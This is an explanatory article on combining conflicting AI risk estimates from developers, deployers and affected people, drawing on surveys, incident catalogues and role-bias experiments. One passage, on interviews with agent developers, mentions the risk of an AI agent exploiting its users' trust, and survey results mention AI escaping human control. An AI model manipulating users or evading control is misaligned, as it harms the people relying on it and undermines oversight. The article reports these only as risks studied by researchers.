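# Aggregating conflicting risk judgments from developers, deployers and affected users

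## What counts as a risk judgment, and who makes one?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems help to sort patients, screen job applicants and score borrowers. The company that builds such a system, the hospital or bank that uses it and the people it affects may judge its dangers differently. A risk judgment is an estimate of how likely a harm is or how severe it would be, or a verdict on whether it is acceptable. Deciding whether to switch the system on requires combining several such judgments into one, which is called aggregation. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have studied aggregation for generations, mostly for other subjects, and their methods range from averaging probabilities to taking votes.

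### Likelihood, severity and acceptability

"Risk" is a loose word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five technical uses of it. The word can mean an unwanted event (lung cancer is a risk for smokers), the cause of one (smoking is a health risk), or the probability that the event happens. It can also describe a decision made with known probabilities. The remaining use, which an American study of nuclear reactor safety brought into risk analysis in 1975, is now standard in many disciplines:

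risk = probability × severity

If severity means the number of deaths, a 1% chance of an accident that kills 200 people is a risk of two expected deaths.

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, gives almost the same definition. Neither definition requires multiplying the two. Keeping them separate has some merit, because multiplication can give the same result for a fairly likely bruise and a very unlikely death, and many people who would accept the first risk would refuse the second.

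Disagreement about likelihood is disagreement about facts, such as how often this software will miss a sick patient and how often the patient will be harmed as a result, even if nobody knows those facts yet. Disagreement about severity is only partly factual. Doctors can assess whether an injury is permanent, but medical knowledge can't determine whether a lasting fear of hospitals is worse than a broken wrist.

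Whether a risk is acceptable depends on who gains and who loses. Two people can agree that the chance of a disabling injury is 3% but disagree about whether to accept it. One may think shorter waits for thousands of patients justify the risk, while the other objects that the person who ends up disabled never agreed to it. NIST defines an organisation's risk tolerance as its readiness to bear a risk in pursuit of its objectives, and leaves each organisation to set its own level. But NIST also points out that the risk remaining after all precautions falls directly on users and affected communities, so an organisation may be setting its tolerance for a risk that other people bear.

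Facts and values are also hard to separate in risk judgments. In the encyclopedia's example, the evidence for a serious defect in an aircraft engine is inconclusive. Grounding a sound plane causes a delay, while clearing a faulty one may lead to a crash. How much evidence to demand before acting therefore depends on how bad each mistake would be. An engineer who leaves a suspected but unproved fault out of a risk estimate has taken a position on that, perhaps without noticing. Lay estimates can reflect values as well. Psychologists in the 1970s often treated people's sense of a risk as their guess at the objective figure, but later work found that it depends heavily on other things, such as whether people feel in control. A member of the public who gives a high estimate may be partly predicting harm and partly objecting to the risk.

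### Developers, deployers and affected people

A developer is an organisation, or its staff, that builds or trains an AI system. A deployer, such as a hospital, city or employer, puts the system to use. Affected people are those who use the system or are subject to its decisions, and who bear the harm if it fails. In the AI Act, a developer is called a "provider", a term that also covers a firm that has someone else build a system and then sells it under its own name. In MIT's list of AI actors, *Affected Stakeholder* covers only people whom a system affects indirectly, and users are a separate category.

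Each party knows things that the others mostly do not. Developers know from testing which data the model handled well and which faults turned up, and they know what safeguards it has. But they often do not know how customers will use the product, as NIST observes, and laboratory measurements may not match real use.

Deployers know the conditions of use, such as how thin the staffing is at night, how many patients need an interpreter, and whether tired doctors ever overrule the system. *Recital 93 Notification and information of persons by the deployer* (ai-act-law.eu), part of the preamble to the EU AI Act, calls deployers "best placed" to understand concrete use, and so able to spot risks that nobody foresaw during development. NIST warns, however, that deployers may not recognise that their particular use carries different risks from those the developer had in mind.

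Affected people know the consequences, including ones that appear after their file is closed, such as a complication a week later or wages lost during recovery. NIST's *Audience* (2023) lists end users and potentially affected communities among the groups that can explain a system's context, report its actual impacts and propose limits on its operation.

Health regulation in England already treats the developer's knowledge and the deployer's as separate. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* describes two standards. DCB0129 requires developers to assess the risks of a digital health technology, and DCB0160 requires the organisations that adopt it to do the same. Under this guidance, the adopting hospital may demand the developer's safety report, but it must still examine how the system will work in its own setting and look for local risks. A hospital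 that follows the rules therefore has two assessments of the same product, based on different evidence.

The parties also have different things at stake. A developer can gain sales and reputation, but if the product hurts someone, it can lose both and have to pay damages. A hospital may get shorter queues and lower costs, or it may face complaints and legal claims. Patients get quicker care if the system works, but they are the ones injured if it fails. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts judged users and affected stakeholders the most vulnerable, but assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

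An AI expert need not work for a developer. A university researcher, for example, may understand a system thoroughly without being paid by the company that made it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some members of that expert panel may hold posts in organisations with a commercial or policy interest in AI, but the panel still differs from one made up of company staff. Expertise and employer can each affect a person's judgment, and a survey that combines experts with developers' employees cannot separate the two effects.

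The categories of developer, deployer and affected user can also overlap. A hospital that builds software and runs it on its own wards is both developer and deployer, which the AI Act's definitions allow. A nurse who uses the software works for the deployer, but may also be blamed for the software's mistakes and may later be a patient.

Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, deal with such overlaps by asking who decides about a risk, who benefits from it and who is exposed to it. Their medical case is an AI system that designs attachments for a surgical robot, each fitted to one patient. The developer decides how the system works. The surgeon and the patient both benefit from the tool and are both exposed to its failure. The worker who prints the tool is exposed to the risk of a flawed design, but the developer makes the decision and receives the benefit. A regulator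 might decide whether anyone may use the system, yet neither benefit from it nor be exposed to its risks. Because the developer's relation to the patient differs from its relation to the worker, the phrase "the developer's risk" is incomplete unless it specifies who could be injured. Identifying these roles does not settle the ethical question of whether one party may impose a risk on another.

### One hospital, three numbers

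In an invented example, a hospital is considering an AI triage assistant, software that reads a new patient's symptoms and measurements and proposes how urgently a doctor should see them. The main danger is that it places a gravely ill person at the back of the queue. The hospital asks for estimates of the chance that the assistant will cause at least one serious injury in a year. The developer says 1%, the hospital's own staff say 3%, and a patients' panel says 20%. The hospital's risk limit is 5%, above which it will not deploy the assistant.

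Two of the three estimates are under the limit. The median of all three (the middle number) is 3%, which is also under the limit, but the average is 8%, which is over it. The hospital can therefore reach opposite decisions from the same three answers, depending on whether it uses the median or the average.

A manager might hope to escape the difficulty by picking one number, most naturally the hospital's own, since the hospital will have to answer for the result. But that is an aggregation rule as well. Write the combined figure as

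combined = *a* × 1% + *b* × 3% + *c* × 20%

where *a*, *b* and *c* are the weights given to the developer, the hospital and the patients, and add up to 1. The average sets all three to one third. Going with the hospital sets *b* to 1 and the others to 0, which amounts to treating the test results and the patients' experience as worthless once the hospital has spoken. Perhaps the hospital's staff have already taken both into account, and then the choice is reasonable, but it needs that defence. Accepting the supplier's figure because no other is on file sets *a* to 1. Taking the highest number, for safety's sake, is a rule of another form: it hands every party a veto, including a party that has simply made a mistake.

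All this assumes that the three parties answered the same question, but they may have understood "serious" differently. In the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), on reporting incidents with high-risk AI, serious harm to health can include a hospital stay, a temporary impairment of a bodily function, or a psychological illness that keeps someone from significant activities of daily life. The American rule for importers of medical devices is narrower. *If I am an importer, what information must I submit*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines an injury as serious if it threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage.

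Suppose the assistant wrongly ranks a patient as low priority, and the patient gets worse in the waiting room, spends three nights on a ward and recovers completely. This is a serious harm under the European draft but may well not be under the American definition. A developer with the American list in mind and a panel with something like the European one could therefore foresee the same events and still report different probabilities of serious harm.

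Evidence from hospitals suggests that the gap can be large. *Getting the whole story* matched patients' complaints with staff reports to compare how the two groups rated the harm in the same incidents of unsafe care. Patients reported more harm than staff in 59.6% of the events. Of the 78 events that patients described as major harm or death, staff had recorded 69.2% as low harm, no harm or a near miss. Patients put 17.5% of all the matched events in the two most serious classes, compared with 2.9% for staff.

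If the same factor applied to the triage assistant, six times as many events would count as serious. Assuming the events are independent, the hospital's 3% would become about 17%, close to the panel's 20%, even if the two agreed about what the software will do. The factor is probably too high for general use, because it comes from incidents that had led patients to complain. Part of the gap also arose because patients sometimes blamed the hospital for a bad outcome when staff did not. The triage question allows the same disagreement, since "cause" is as open to interpretation as "serious". If the assistant gives a bad ranking and a doctor fails to correct it, the Commission's draft would count the assistant as an indirect cause of the injury, but a developer might not.

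Patients and professionals also seem to use different criteria. In *Severity and Management of Adverse Drug Reactions*, a survey on side effects of medicines, patients tended to rate severity by the effect on their daily lives, and health professionals by clinical information. But role doesn't explain all the variation. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2020) asked 287 nurses at two hospitals to score the harm in the same nine incident scenarios. The nurses' agreement was 0.21 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

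### Drawing out estimates and checking them

Muddled questions can be remedied by elicitation, a planned procedure for getting estimates from people, along with how uncertain those estimates are. For the triage assistant, it would begin with a written list of the injuries that count and a test for when the assistant has caused one. It would also specify what the assistant is being compared with, because nurses working without software miss sick patients too, so the harm the assistant adds is not the same as all the harm that occurs while it is running. Each party would then give a range as well as a best guess, because a panel that puts the risk at 20% but thinks it could be anything from 2% to 50% is much less certain than one that puts it between 18% and 22%, and the hospital needs to know which it has.

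Saeri and colleagues show how much a risk judgment has to specify. They gave their experts a five-year horizon, scenarios with and without extra safeguards, and a severity scale from negligible to catastrophic, with a threshold for each level, such as more than a million deaths for catastrophic. The experts then spread their probability over the levels. Even so, the researchers caution that small changes to the thresholds could move some risks across the 10% mark they used for comparison, and that experts may have had different harms in mind, with one thinking of financial losses and another of deaths.

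A carefully elicited number can still be wrong. Calibration measures how closely the probabilities people state match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if rain falls on about a fifth of the days for which she gives a 20% chance. But a well-calibrated forecast can still be unhelpful. In a town where it rains one day in five, a forecaster who says 20% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts cannot help people tell wet days from dry ones. Saeri and colleagues say explicitly that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

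Checking the risk estimates for the triage assistant would take many trials. If a hundred similar hospitals used it for a year, about one would see a serious injury by the developer's estimate, about three by the hospital's and about twenty by the patients'. That many results would make it easy to distinguish a 20% risk from a 1% risk, but 3% could be distinguished from 1% only with luck. One hospital provides only one outcome in a year, most likely no injury. That wouldn't show whose estimate was right, because even the patients' panel gave it an 80% chance.

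## How far apart are developers, deployers and affected people?

The 1%, 3% and 20% in the hospital example were invented. Most published measurements compare AI experts with the general public. This is a rough substitute for comparing developers with affected people, and it leaves out deployers, but it does give an idea of how wide the gap is. Some smaller studies examine which risks each party notices.

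### AI experts and the public

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, had members of the German public and academic AI experts rate short scenarios from the same set of 71, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each participant rated a random 15 on how likely the development was within ten years, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from -100 to +100. Their public sample of 1,100 people roughly matched the German population in age, gender, region and social status. The researchers recruited the 119 experts through their own contacts, published email addresses and colleagues who passed the invitation on, so the experts may not be typical of AI academics.

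The mean perceived risk was 19.3 among the experts and 34.7 among the public. The experts also saw more benefit (15.3 against -5.2) and thought the scenarios more likely to come true (25.2 against 12.7). Their overall verdict was still slightly negative, at -4.0, compared with -19.7 for the public. The 15-point gap in risk is small compared with the spread within each group, where the standard deviation, a measure of how far ratings typically lie from the average, was about 60 points. Some of that spread presumably comes from differences between the scenarios, which range from better health to the end of humanity.

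Brauner and colleagues then fitted an equation for each group, predicting a person's overall verdict from how much benefit and risk that person saw:

experts: value = -10.1 + 0.623 × benefit - 0.195 × risk

public: value = -3.6 + 0.703 × benefit - 0.361 × risk

The experts weighed benefit about 3.2 times as heavily as risk, but the public weighed it only 1.95 times as heavily. The experts' ratio is imprecise because, with 119 experts, the margin of error on their risk weight runs from about 0.08 to 0.31, which alone would allow a ratio between 2 and 8.

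Nearly all of the gap between the two groups' verdicts comes from how risky and how useful they think AI will be, and very little comes from how they weigh risk against usefulness. Putting the public's average ratings into the experts' equation gives about -20, almost exactly the verdict the public reached with its own weights. The experts' equation gives risk less weight, but it also starts from a lower point, so the lighter weight makes little difference. The ratings of risk and usefulness may still partly reflect the groups' values.

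The two groups mostly agreed about which scenarios were more likely (correlation 0.73). Compared with the experts, the public thought AI was more likely to destroy humanity, escape human control and make people lonely. The experts thought AI was more likely to improve health and become humorous, but also to favour certain groups of people, so they were not more optimistic about everything.

The gap looks wider in the United States. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports two Pew Research Center surveys from 2024, one of 5,410 adults in August and one of 1,013 people who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them, conducted between August and October. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. AI would benefit them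 personally, according to 76% of the experts and 24% of the public. Job losses seriously worried 56% of the public and 25% of the experts.

Experts and the public were almost equally concerned about other risks. In both groups, 55% were highly concerned about biased decisions, and experts were slightly more worried than the public about people getting inaccurate information from AI (70% against 66%). Majorities of both groups feared that the government would regulate AI too little. Experts were much more pessimistic on one question, with 62% expecting fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. The average gap in "perceived risk" therefore depends a lot on which risks researchers ask about.

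The measured gap also depends on whom the surveys ask. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, as well as from members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding forecasting record. Its eighth round ran in April and May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 57.5% of the experts, 69.8% of the superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. The gap between experts and the public was therefore 15.5 points, compared with the 39 points McClain and colleagues had found on much the same question. The superforecasters' answer counts against the view that optimism about AI comes from working in the field, because their expertise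 is in forecasting.

The LEAP panel agreed more closely about personal relationships. About two thirds of experts (68.4%) and the public (66.7%) expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful ones, compared with 50.9% of superforecasters. Although the public was more negative about AI than the experts were, it also expected AI to matter less. On a ten-level scale of technological importance, where credit cards are level 7 and electricity is level 8, the public's average forecast for AI in 2040 was 7.25 and the experts' was 8.06. Brauner and colleagues found something similar in Germany, where the public thought most developments less likely than the experts did.

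### American opinion in late 2026

The American public has not moved towards the experts since 2024. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five recent surveys that used random samples, and all five had more negative answers than positive ones. The size of the margin varied with the wording. Pew's June 2026 survey offered a middle option, which 37% chose, while 52% were "more concerned than excited" and 9% were more excited than concerned. In August 2024, 51% were more concerned and 11% more excited. Since opinion barely changed on that question, the LEAP public's much more positive 42% probably reflects who was on the panel, or how the question was asked, more than a change in opinion.

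Other polls suggest that people are concerned about the pace of AI development, its effect on their daily lives and the leaders of AI companies. In a September poll of 2,140 adults, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). "Too fast" was the majority view among both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%). In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also from September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected the opposite, while 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

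In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Polls like this measure how many people are worried, not how likely they think the harm is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can reasonably be very concerned about it, and so can someone who puts it at 50%. The 73% therefore cannot be averaged with a developer's estimate that a particular harm has a 1% chance of happening.

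### What each party notices

People can only disagree about the probability of a harm if someone has thought of it. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared the risks that developers write down, those that researchers write about, and those that have led to reported incidents. The developers' risks came from model cards, the pages that describe AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face. The researchers' risks came from MIT's repository of 967 risks from 43 published frameworks, and the incidents came from the AI Incident Database, which held 869 drawn from news reports. The team used a language model to help sort all three sets, and its labels for the developers' risks matched human labels in 84% of a small sample.

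Most developers had written nothing at all. Of 461,181 model cards, 14% had a section on risks or limitations, and about 85% of those sections were empty of substance, usually because the developer had left the template as it was. That leaves roughly 2% of cards with a stated risk. These developers wrote mainly about bias and toxic content (44% of the risks they mentioned) and about technical failures and weak performance (37%). Both are real problems, and together they make up about half of the recorded incidents. The rest of the list looks quite different from one source to another:

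| Kind of risk | Developers' model cards | Research frameworks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, including fraud | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of the incidents. In one case, scammers used faked videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. The closest warning that Rao and colleagues cite from a model card is "outputs realistic faces", which is accurate but would not help anyone prevent a scam. They conclude that developers and researchers both overlook malicious use. The figures support this much more strongly for developers, at 4% compared with 22% of incidents, than for researchers, at 17%.

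The incident column is also an imperfect measure of harm. A faked video makes the news the same week, while a slow loss of jobs or skills may never be recorded as an incident. Rao and colleagues defend the researchers' interest in social harms for this reason. Omitting a risk is also different from estimating it at zero. A developer who leaves out fraud may think it is unlikely, think it is the customer's problem, or never have considered it.

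Interviews can help distinguish between some of these possibilities. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM who build AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The most common concern was inaccuracy, raised by 19 developers, because an early mistake can spoil every later step. Sixteen were concerned about actions that nobody could explain or trace, and 14 about leaks of confidential or personal information. The developers focused less on wider effects on society, such as lost jobs.

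Each developer also ranked five risks they had marked as relevant to their own product and explained the order. They discussed whether a risk would make the agent do its task badly (14 of 35), deter users (13), cause serious failures once customers were using it (12), break regulations (11) or hinder business aims (9). One developer had postponed addressing the risk that the agent would exploit its users' trust, because it belonged much later on the product's roadmap. Fifteen described risks they did not consider their responsibility, because another team had built the component or the matter was outside their job.

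The study covered a single company, and all the participants had already worked on the risks of their product, so developers elsewhere may well pay less attention to risks. Unlike the model cards, the interviews show that developers sometimes know about a risk and still leave it for later or for someone else. A developer may therefore rank a risk low because they think it can wait or is someone else's job, which has little to do with how likely the harm is.

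Lay people also overlook some risks. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans scenarios about an imaginary chatbot, many of them adapted from real incidents. Half of the participants read only how someone was using the chatbot and had to suggest what might go wrong. Their most common answers were poor output (27.8%) and made-up information (26.7%). Few mentioned malicious use or the way developers collect and use data.

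Participants were better at working out consequences. In one scenario a chatbot suggests a recipe containing nuts for a guest with an allergy, and in another it gives a wrong answer for a trivia night. Both show the same technical fault, a failure of common sense, but participants connected the recipe with bodily injury and the trivia answer with false beliefs. A developer testing for common sense in general could miss that distinction. Across the scenarios, participants came up with a wider range of harms than when asked about AI's impact in the abstract.

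Li and colleagues' sample was unusual, as 93% already used generative AI. People who did not use it mentioned data misuse more often, and they can also be affected if an employer or a bank uses AI on them. The scenarios also cast most participants as the chatbot's user, which the researchers acknowledge may have kept them from thinking about users who mean harm. When Quinnipiac pollsters raised the subject with Americans, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. So Li and colleagues' participants probably didn't mention malicious use because it didn't come to mind, and their silence should not count as a judgment that it is rare.

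Anyone combining risk judgments needs to take as much care over the list of risks as over the estimates. If a hospital asked its supplier, staff and patients to name their main worries, they might all omit deliberate misuse, and no formula for combining their answers could add it.

### Forecasts, causes and values

The disagreements that remain could be about facts or about values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to measure the share of each using interviews from the Lex Friedman Podcast, which has many guests from science and technology. They used language models to break the guests' arguments about AI into separate premises, including unstated ones. Each premise was a claim about present facts, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgment. They then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same subject and looked for where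 they contradicted each other. Their main figures cover only "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the others were settled.

On whether AI threatens human existence, 40.1% of the root disagreements were about causes, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about present facts and 11.1% about values. On jobs, 47.8% were about forecasts, 37.8% about causes and 6.7% about values. If forecasts and causal claims count as factual, about 85% of the root disagreements over existential risk and 93% of those over jobs were about facts.

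By contrast, value judgments accounted for about a third of the disagreements about human relationships, although there were too few arguments to rule out chance as the reason values came up more often than expected. Eugenia Kuyda argued on the podcast that conversational AI can make people less lonely. Andrew Huberman did not dispute the effect, but he thought human company was better in a way that measurements of loneliness do not capture, so more data on loneliness would do little to settle their disagreement.

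Some disputes are about both facts and values. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will be widely shared and whether the damage will correct itself, which evidence could in principle settle. They also disagree about how urgently a government should act to help people who lose out from a change that is good on average, and better forecasts alone would not settle that.

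These proportions describe podcast guests, most of them experts or people close to the field. A patient facing a triage assistant has far more at stake, so values may well play a larger part in that setting. Still, the German survey found a similar pattern, with experts and the public differing mainly in how much risk and benefit they saw.

### Developers and deployers themselves

Academic experts are a doubtful stand-in for developers. Brauner and colleagues describe the experts they surveyed as elites who shape AI development, but half had five years' experience or less in the field, and 11 of the 119 claimed only basic knowledge of AI. Experts' views also seem to vary with where they work. McClain and colleagues found that 60% of the experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.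 Even the private-company figure doesn't isolate the views of AI developers, because some of those companies may only use AI.

Differences within a group can be as large as those between groups. In the same survey, 63% of male experts expected AI to be good for the country, compared with only 36% of female experts. That 27-point gap is wider than the one LEAP found between its experts and the public.

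Some people inside the leading AI companies are more alarmed than most of their critics. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act as people intend) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes his colleague Samuel Marks, who said that senior employees tend to be more concerned. TechSpot reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while those at Anthropic understood them and raced ahead anyway.

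Companies also differ in how openly their leaders discuss extreme risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (July 2025) recorded that Google DeepMind's leaders regularly talked about these risks in interviews, that the leaders of its parent company did not, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek did not discuss them at all. Such silence is little evidence of what a company's staff believe.

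Hubinger's figure refers to future systems far more powerful than today's, so it doesn't contradict the triage example, where the developer gave the lowest number. A developer can consistently believe that a triage assistant is safe and that superintelligence might be fatal. Statements from a few outspoken employees also don't show how common their view is. Surveys of researchers have a similar weakness. In one from 2023, half of the respondents put the chance of AI causing extinction or a comparable disaster at 5% or more. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because he thought the questions assumed an apocalyptic view of AI. If others declined for the same reason, the survey's result was too high.

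Deployers are the least studied of the three parties. None of the surveys above reports their answers separately. McClain and colleagues had too few experts from government and non-profit organisations to show their views separately, and the IBM interviews contain only second-hand evidence. One developer said that clients in regulated fields wanted a record of every step an agent took, and another said that clients always worried about passing ID numbers to outside tools. This suggests that deployers care about accountability and data security, but they may also have concerns they wouldn't raise with a supplier, such as whether their own staff will check the output. The closest direct comparison is the hospital study in which patients rated the harm from incidents higher than staff did, but it dealt with unsafe care in general. A hospital would find very little evidence for judging whether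 its staff's 3% was unusually cautious or relaxed.

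## Does a person's role bias their judgment of risk?

A hospital that receives estimates of 1%, 3% and 20% for the same danger needs to know why they differ before it combines them. Role bias is a systematic shift in judgment caused by a person's position rather than their knowledge. If role bias explains the developer's 1%, the hospital should discount it. But if the developer has run thousands of test cases that nobody else has seen, discounting its estimate would give too little weight to the best evidence available.

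### Four possible causes of a gap

People partly choose their roles. Someone who thinks AI is safe is more likely to take a job building it than someone who fears it, so a developer's staff could be optimistic even if the job changed no one's mind. Researchers can rule out this self-selection by assigning roles at random. Outside the laboratory, they could follow the same people before and after they change jobs.

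The parties may also have different information. Researchers can test for this by giving everyone the same documents and seeing whether the gap between their risk judgments closes. If it does, the hospital mainly needs to get the parties to share their documents.

Values can also affect estimates, because people may give a high one partly to express an objection to the risk. They are less tempted to do this when the question has a right answer and they are paid for getting close to it. If the parties then agree on how likely the harm is but still disagree about accepting it, their values differ.

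The remaining cause is motivated reasoning, in which people who want a conclusion to be true examine the evidence for it less strictly. It is hard to observe directly, so researchers assign roles at random, give everyone the same files and pay for accuracy, then check whether judgments still differ by role.

Researchers can detect a role's bias without knowing the right answer by randomly assigning people to roles and comparing their judgments of the same evidence. Spamann (2019), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, points out that an event has only one true probability. If two groups give different probabilities on average, at least one group must be wrong. The comparison doesn't identify which one, and a role can even improve a person's judgment by offsetting an error in the opposite direction.

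### Experiments with randomly assigned roles

The best-known experiment, reported in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), used a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. Pairs of participants played the two sides. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and guessed how much a judge had awarded the motorcyclist after reading the same material. A guess within $5,000 of the award earned a small bonus. The pair then had half an hour to settle, and legal fees grew every five minutes.

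Some pairs learned their roles before they read the file. The others learned them only after reading it and making their guesses. Autor (2006) explains in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* that the experiment varied the order because people may find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. Consistent with this, pairs who knew their roles while reading were further apart in their guesses and failed to settle more often.

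*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports a later experiment with the same lawsuit. On average, plaintiffs in the ordinary condition guessed an award $21,783 higher than defendants did, a large gap given that the judge had awarded only $30,560. The participants were business students, and accurate guesses earned them money or points towards their grade. The average gap was $6,562 among pairs who settled and $41,800 among those who did not.

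Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Again, fewer pairs settled when they knew their roles before reading, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They still consider the replication a success because the effect was in the same direction. They also found that the two sides weighted the legal arguments differently, and that this difference accounted for the whole effect of knowing one's role early. Their result makes the benefit of hiding roles less certain, but other experiments have found differences between roles in quite different tasks.

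A person's role can quickly bias their judgment, as Spamann's experiment shows. Over six semesters, 391 law students argued a mock insider-trading case, each as a lawyer for the government, a lawyer for the accused traders or a judge. In most semesters, they received their roles and a short file in class and predicted the Supreme Court's ruling 40 minutes later. More than half of the government's lawyers predicted a government win, compared with fewer than a fifth of the traders' lawyers. The judges were in between. The overall gap was 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of 11, and there was no clear difference between men and women.

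Professionals can show the bias too. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) asked 139 auditors from a large accounting firm to judge five difficult cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. They told half to imagine that the company being audited had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved 29% of the company's accounts and the second 21%. Years of experience made no difference. The auditors had good reason to be careful, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a criminal conviction, and their consent forms were titled "Auditor independence and bias".

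In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues recruited members of the public to play buyers, sellers and their agents in the sale of a company. After advising their clients, the agents gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's value. They earned extra money if their estimate was within $3 million of the $14 million estimated by a panel of accounting and finance professors. The sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

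Some agents received a flat fee, some a share of their client's gains and some a chance of future business, but the form of payment had no detectable effect on their private estimates. This suggests that removing financial incentives may not remove role bias. The agents also underestimated how biased they were. Those working for buyers thought their role had lowered their estimate by about $130,000, but their average estimate was $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

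These results suggest that "motivated reasoning" may be too narrow a term for the effect of roles. Spamann notes that the bias lasts after people have given up the role, when they no longer have a motive to favour one side. One explanation is that people prefer a coherent story, so once they lean towards a conclusion, they reinterpret the evidence to fit it. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) supports this with an earlier experiment in which participants' assigned roles affected their own verdicts, and their reading of the evidence shifted in the same direction. An engineer who has spent months explaining why a product is safe may therefore sincerely believe it, even without a financial incentive.

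Roles can also change judgments about what is fair. Babcock and colleagues recount a study in which participants heard that one person had worked seven hours and received $25, and that another had worked ten hours. Participants in the role of the ten-hour worker said they should get $35.24 on average, while those in the role of the seven-hour worker said the other person should get $30.29. The same hourly rate for both would have given the ten-hour worker $35.71. A disagreement about values that remains after the facts are settled may therefore partly result from role bias.

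The gaps in the money experiments were large, but not large enough to explain the gap in the triage example. The sellers' agents gave a figure about 1.8 times as high as the buyers' agents did, while the patients' estimate of 20% is twenty times the developer's 1%. The comparison is loose, because small probabilities can vary by much larger factors than the price of a company. Still, the hospital would be wrong to attribute the whole gap to role bias without first checking what each party knew and what it counted as an injury.

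### Scientists and their employers

Outside the laboratory, people who work for different employers do judge risks differently, but the reason is much harder to find. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic) surveyed 170 members of the Society of Toxicology in the United States and found that toxicologists in industry thought chemicals less harmful than those in universities and government did. *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues) surveyed 150 Canadian toxicologists and compared their answers with the American ones. The table shows how many in each group agreed that animal tests generally predict how people will react to a chemical, and how many agreed that a chemical that causes cancer in animals will also cause it in people.

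| Employer | Animal tests in general, Canada | Cancer evidence, Canada | Cancer evidence, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 68.2% | 42.1% | 22% |
| Universities | 71.7% | 58.3% | 48.9% |
| Government | 68.4% | 56.4% | 52.7% |

In Canada, scientists in industry, universities and government trusted animal tests about equally until a test found cancer. Agreement then fell by 26 points in industry, 13 in universities and 12 in government. This pattern is consistent with motivated reasoning, but not with general ignorance or distrust of animal testing, because industry scientists became more sceptical than the others only when the result was bad for chemicals. But university and government scientists also had less confidence in the cancer findings, so there were probably some professional reasons for doubt unrelated to their employers.

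The Canadian groups had only 37 to 60 people each, so the 16-point gap between industry and universities could be due to chance, although the earlier American survey showed a larger gap in the same direction. Slovic and colleagues warn that the groups also differed in experience. Industry toxicologists had done more product testing and worked more with human subjects, while academics had worked more with animals and less on risk assessment. The surveys are therefore stronger evidence that judgments differ by employer than of why they differ.

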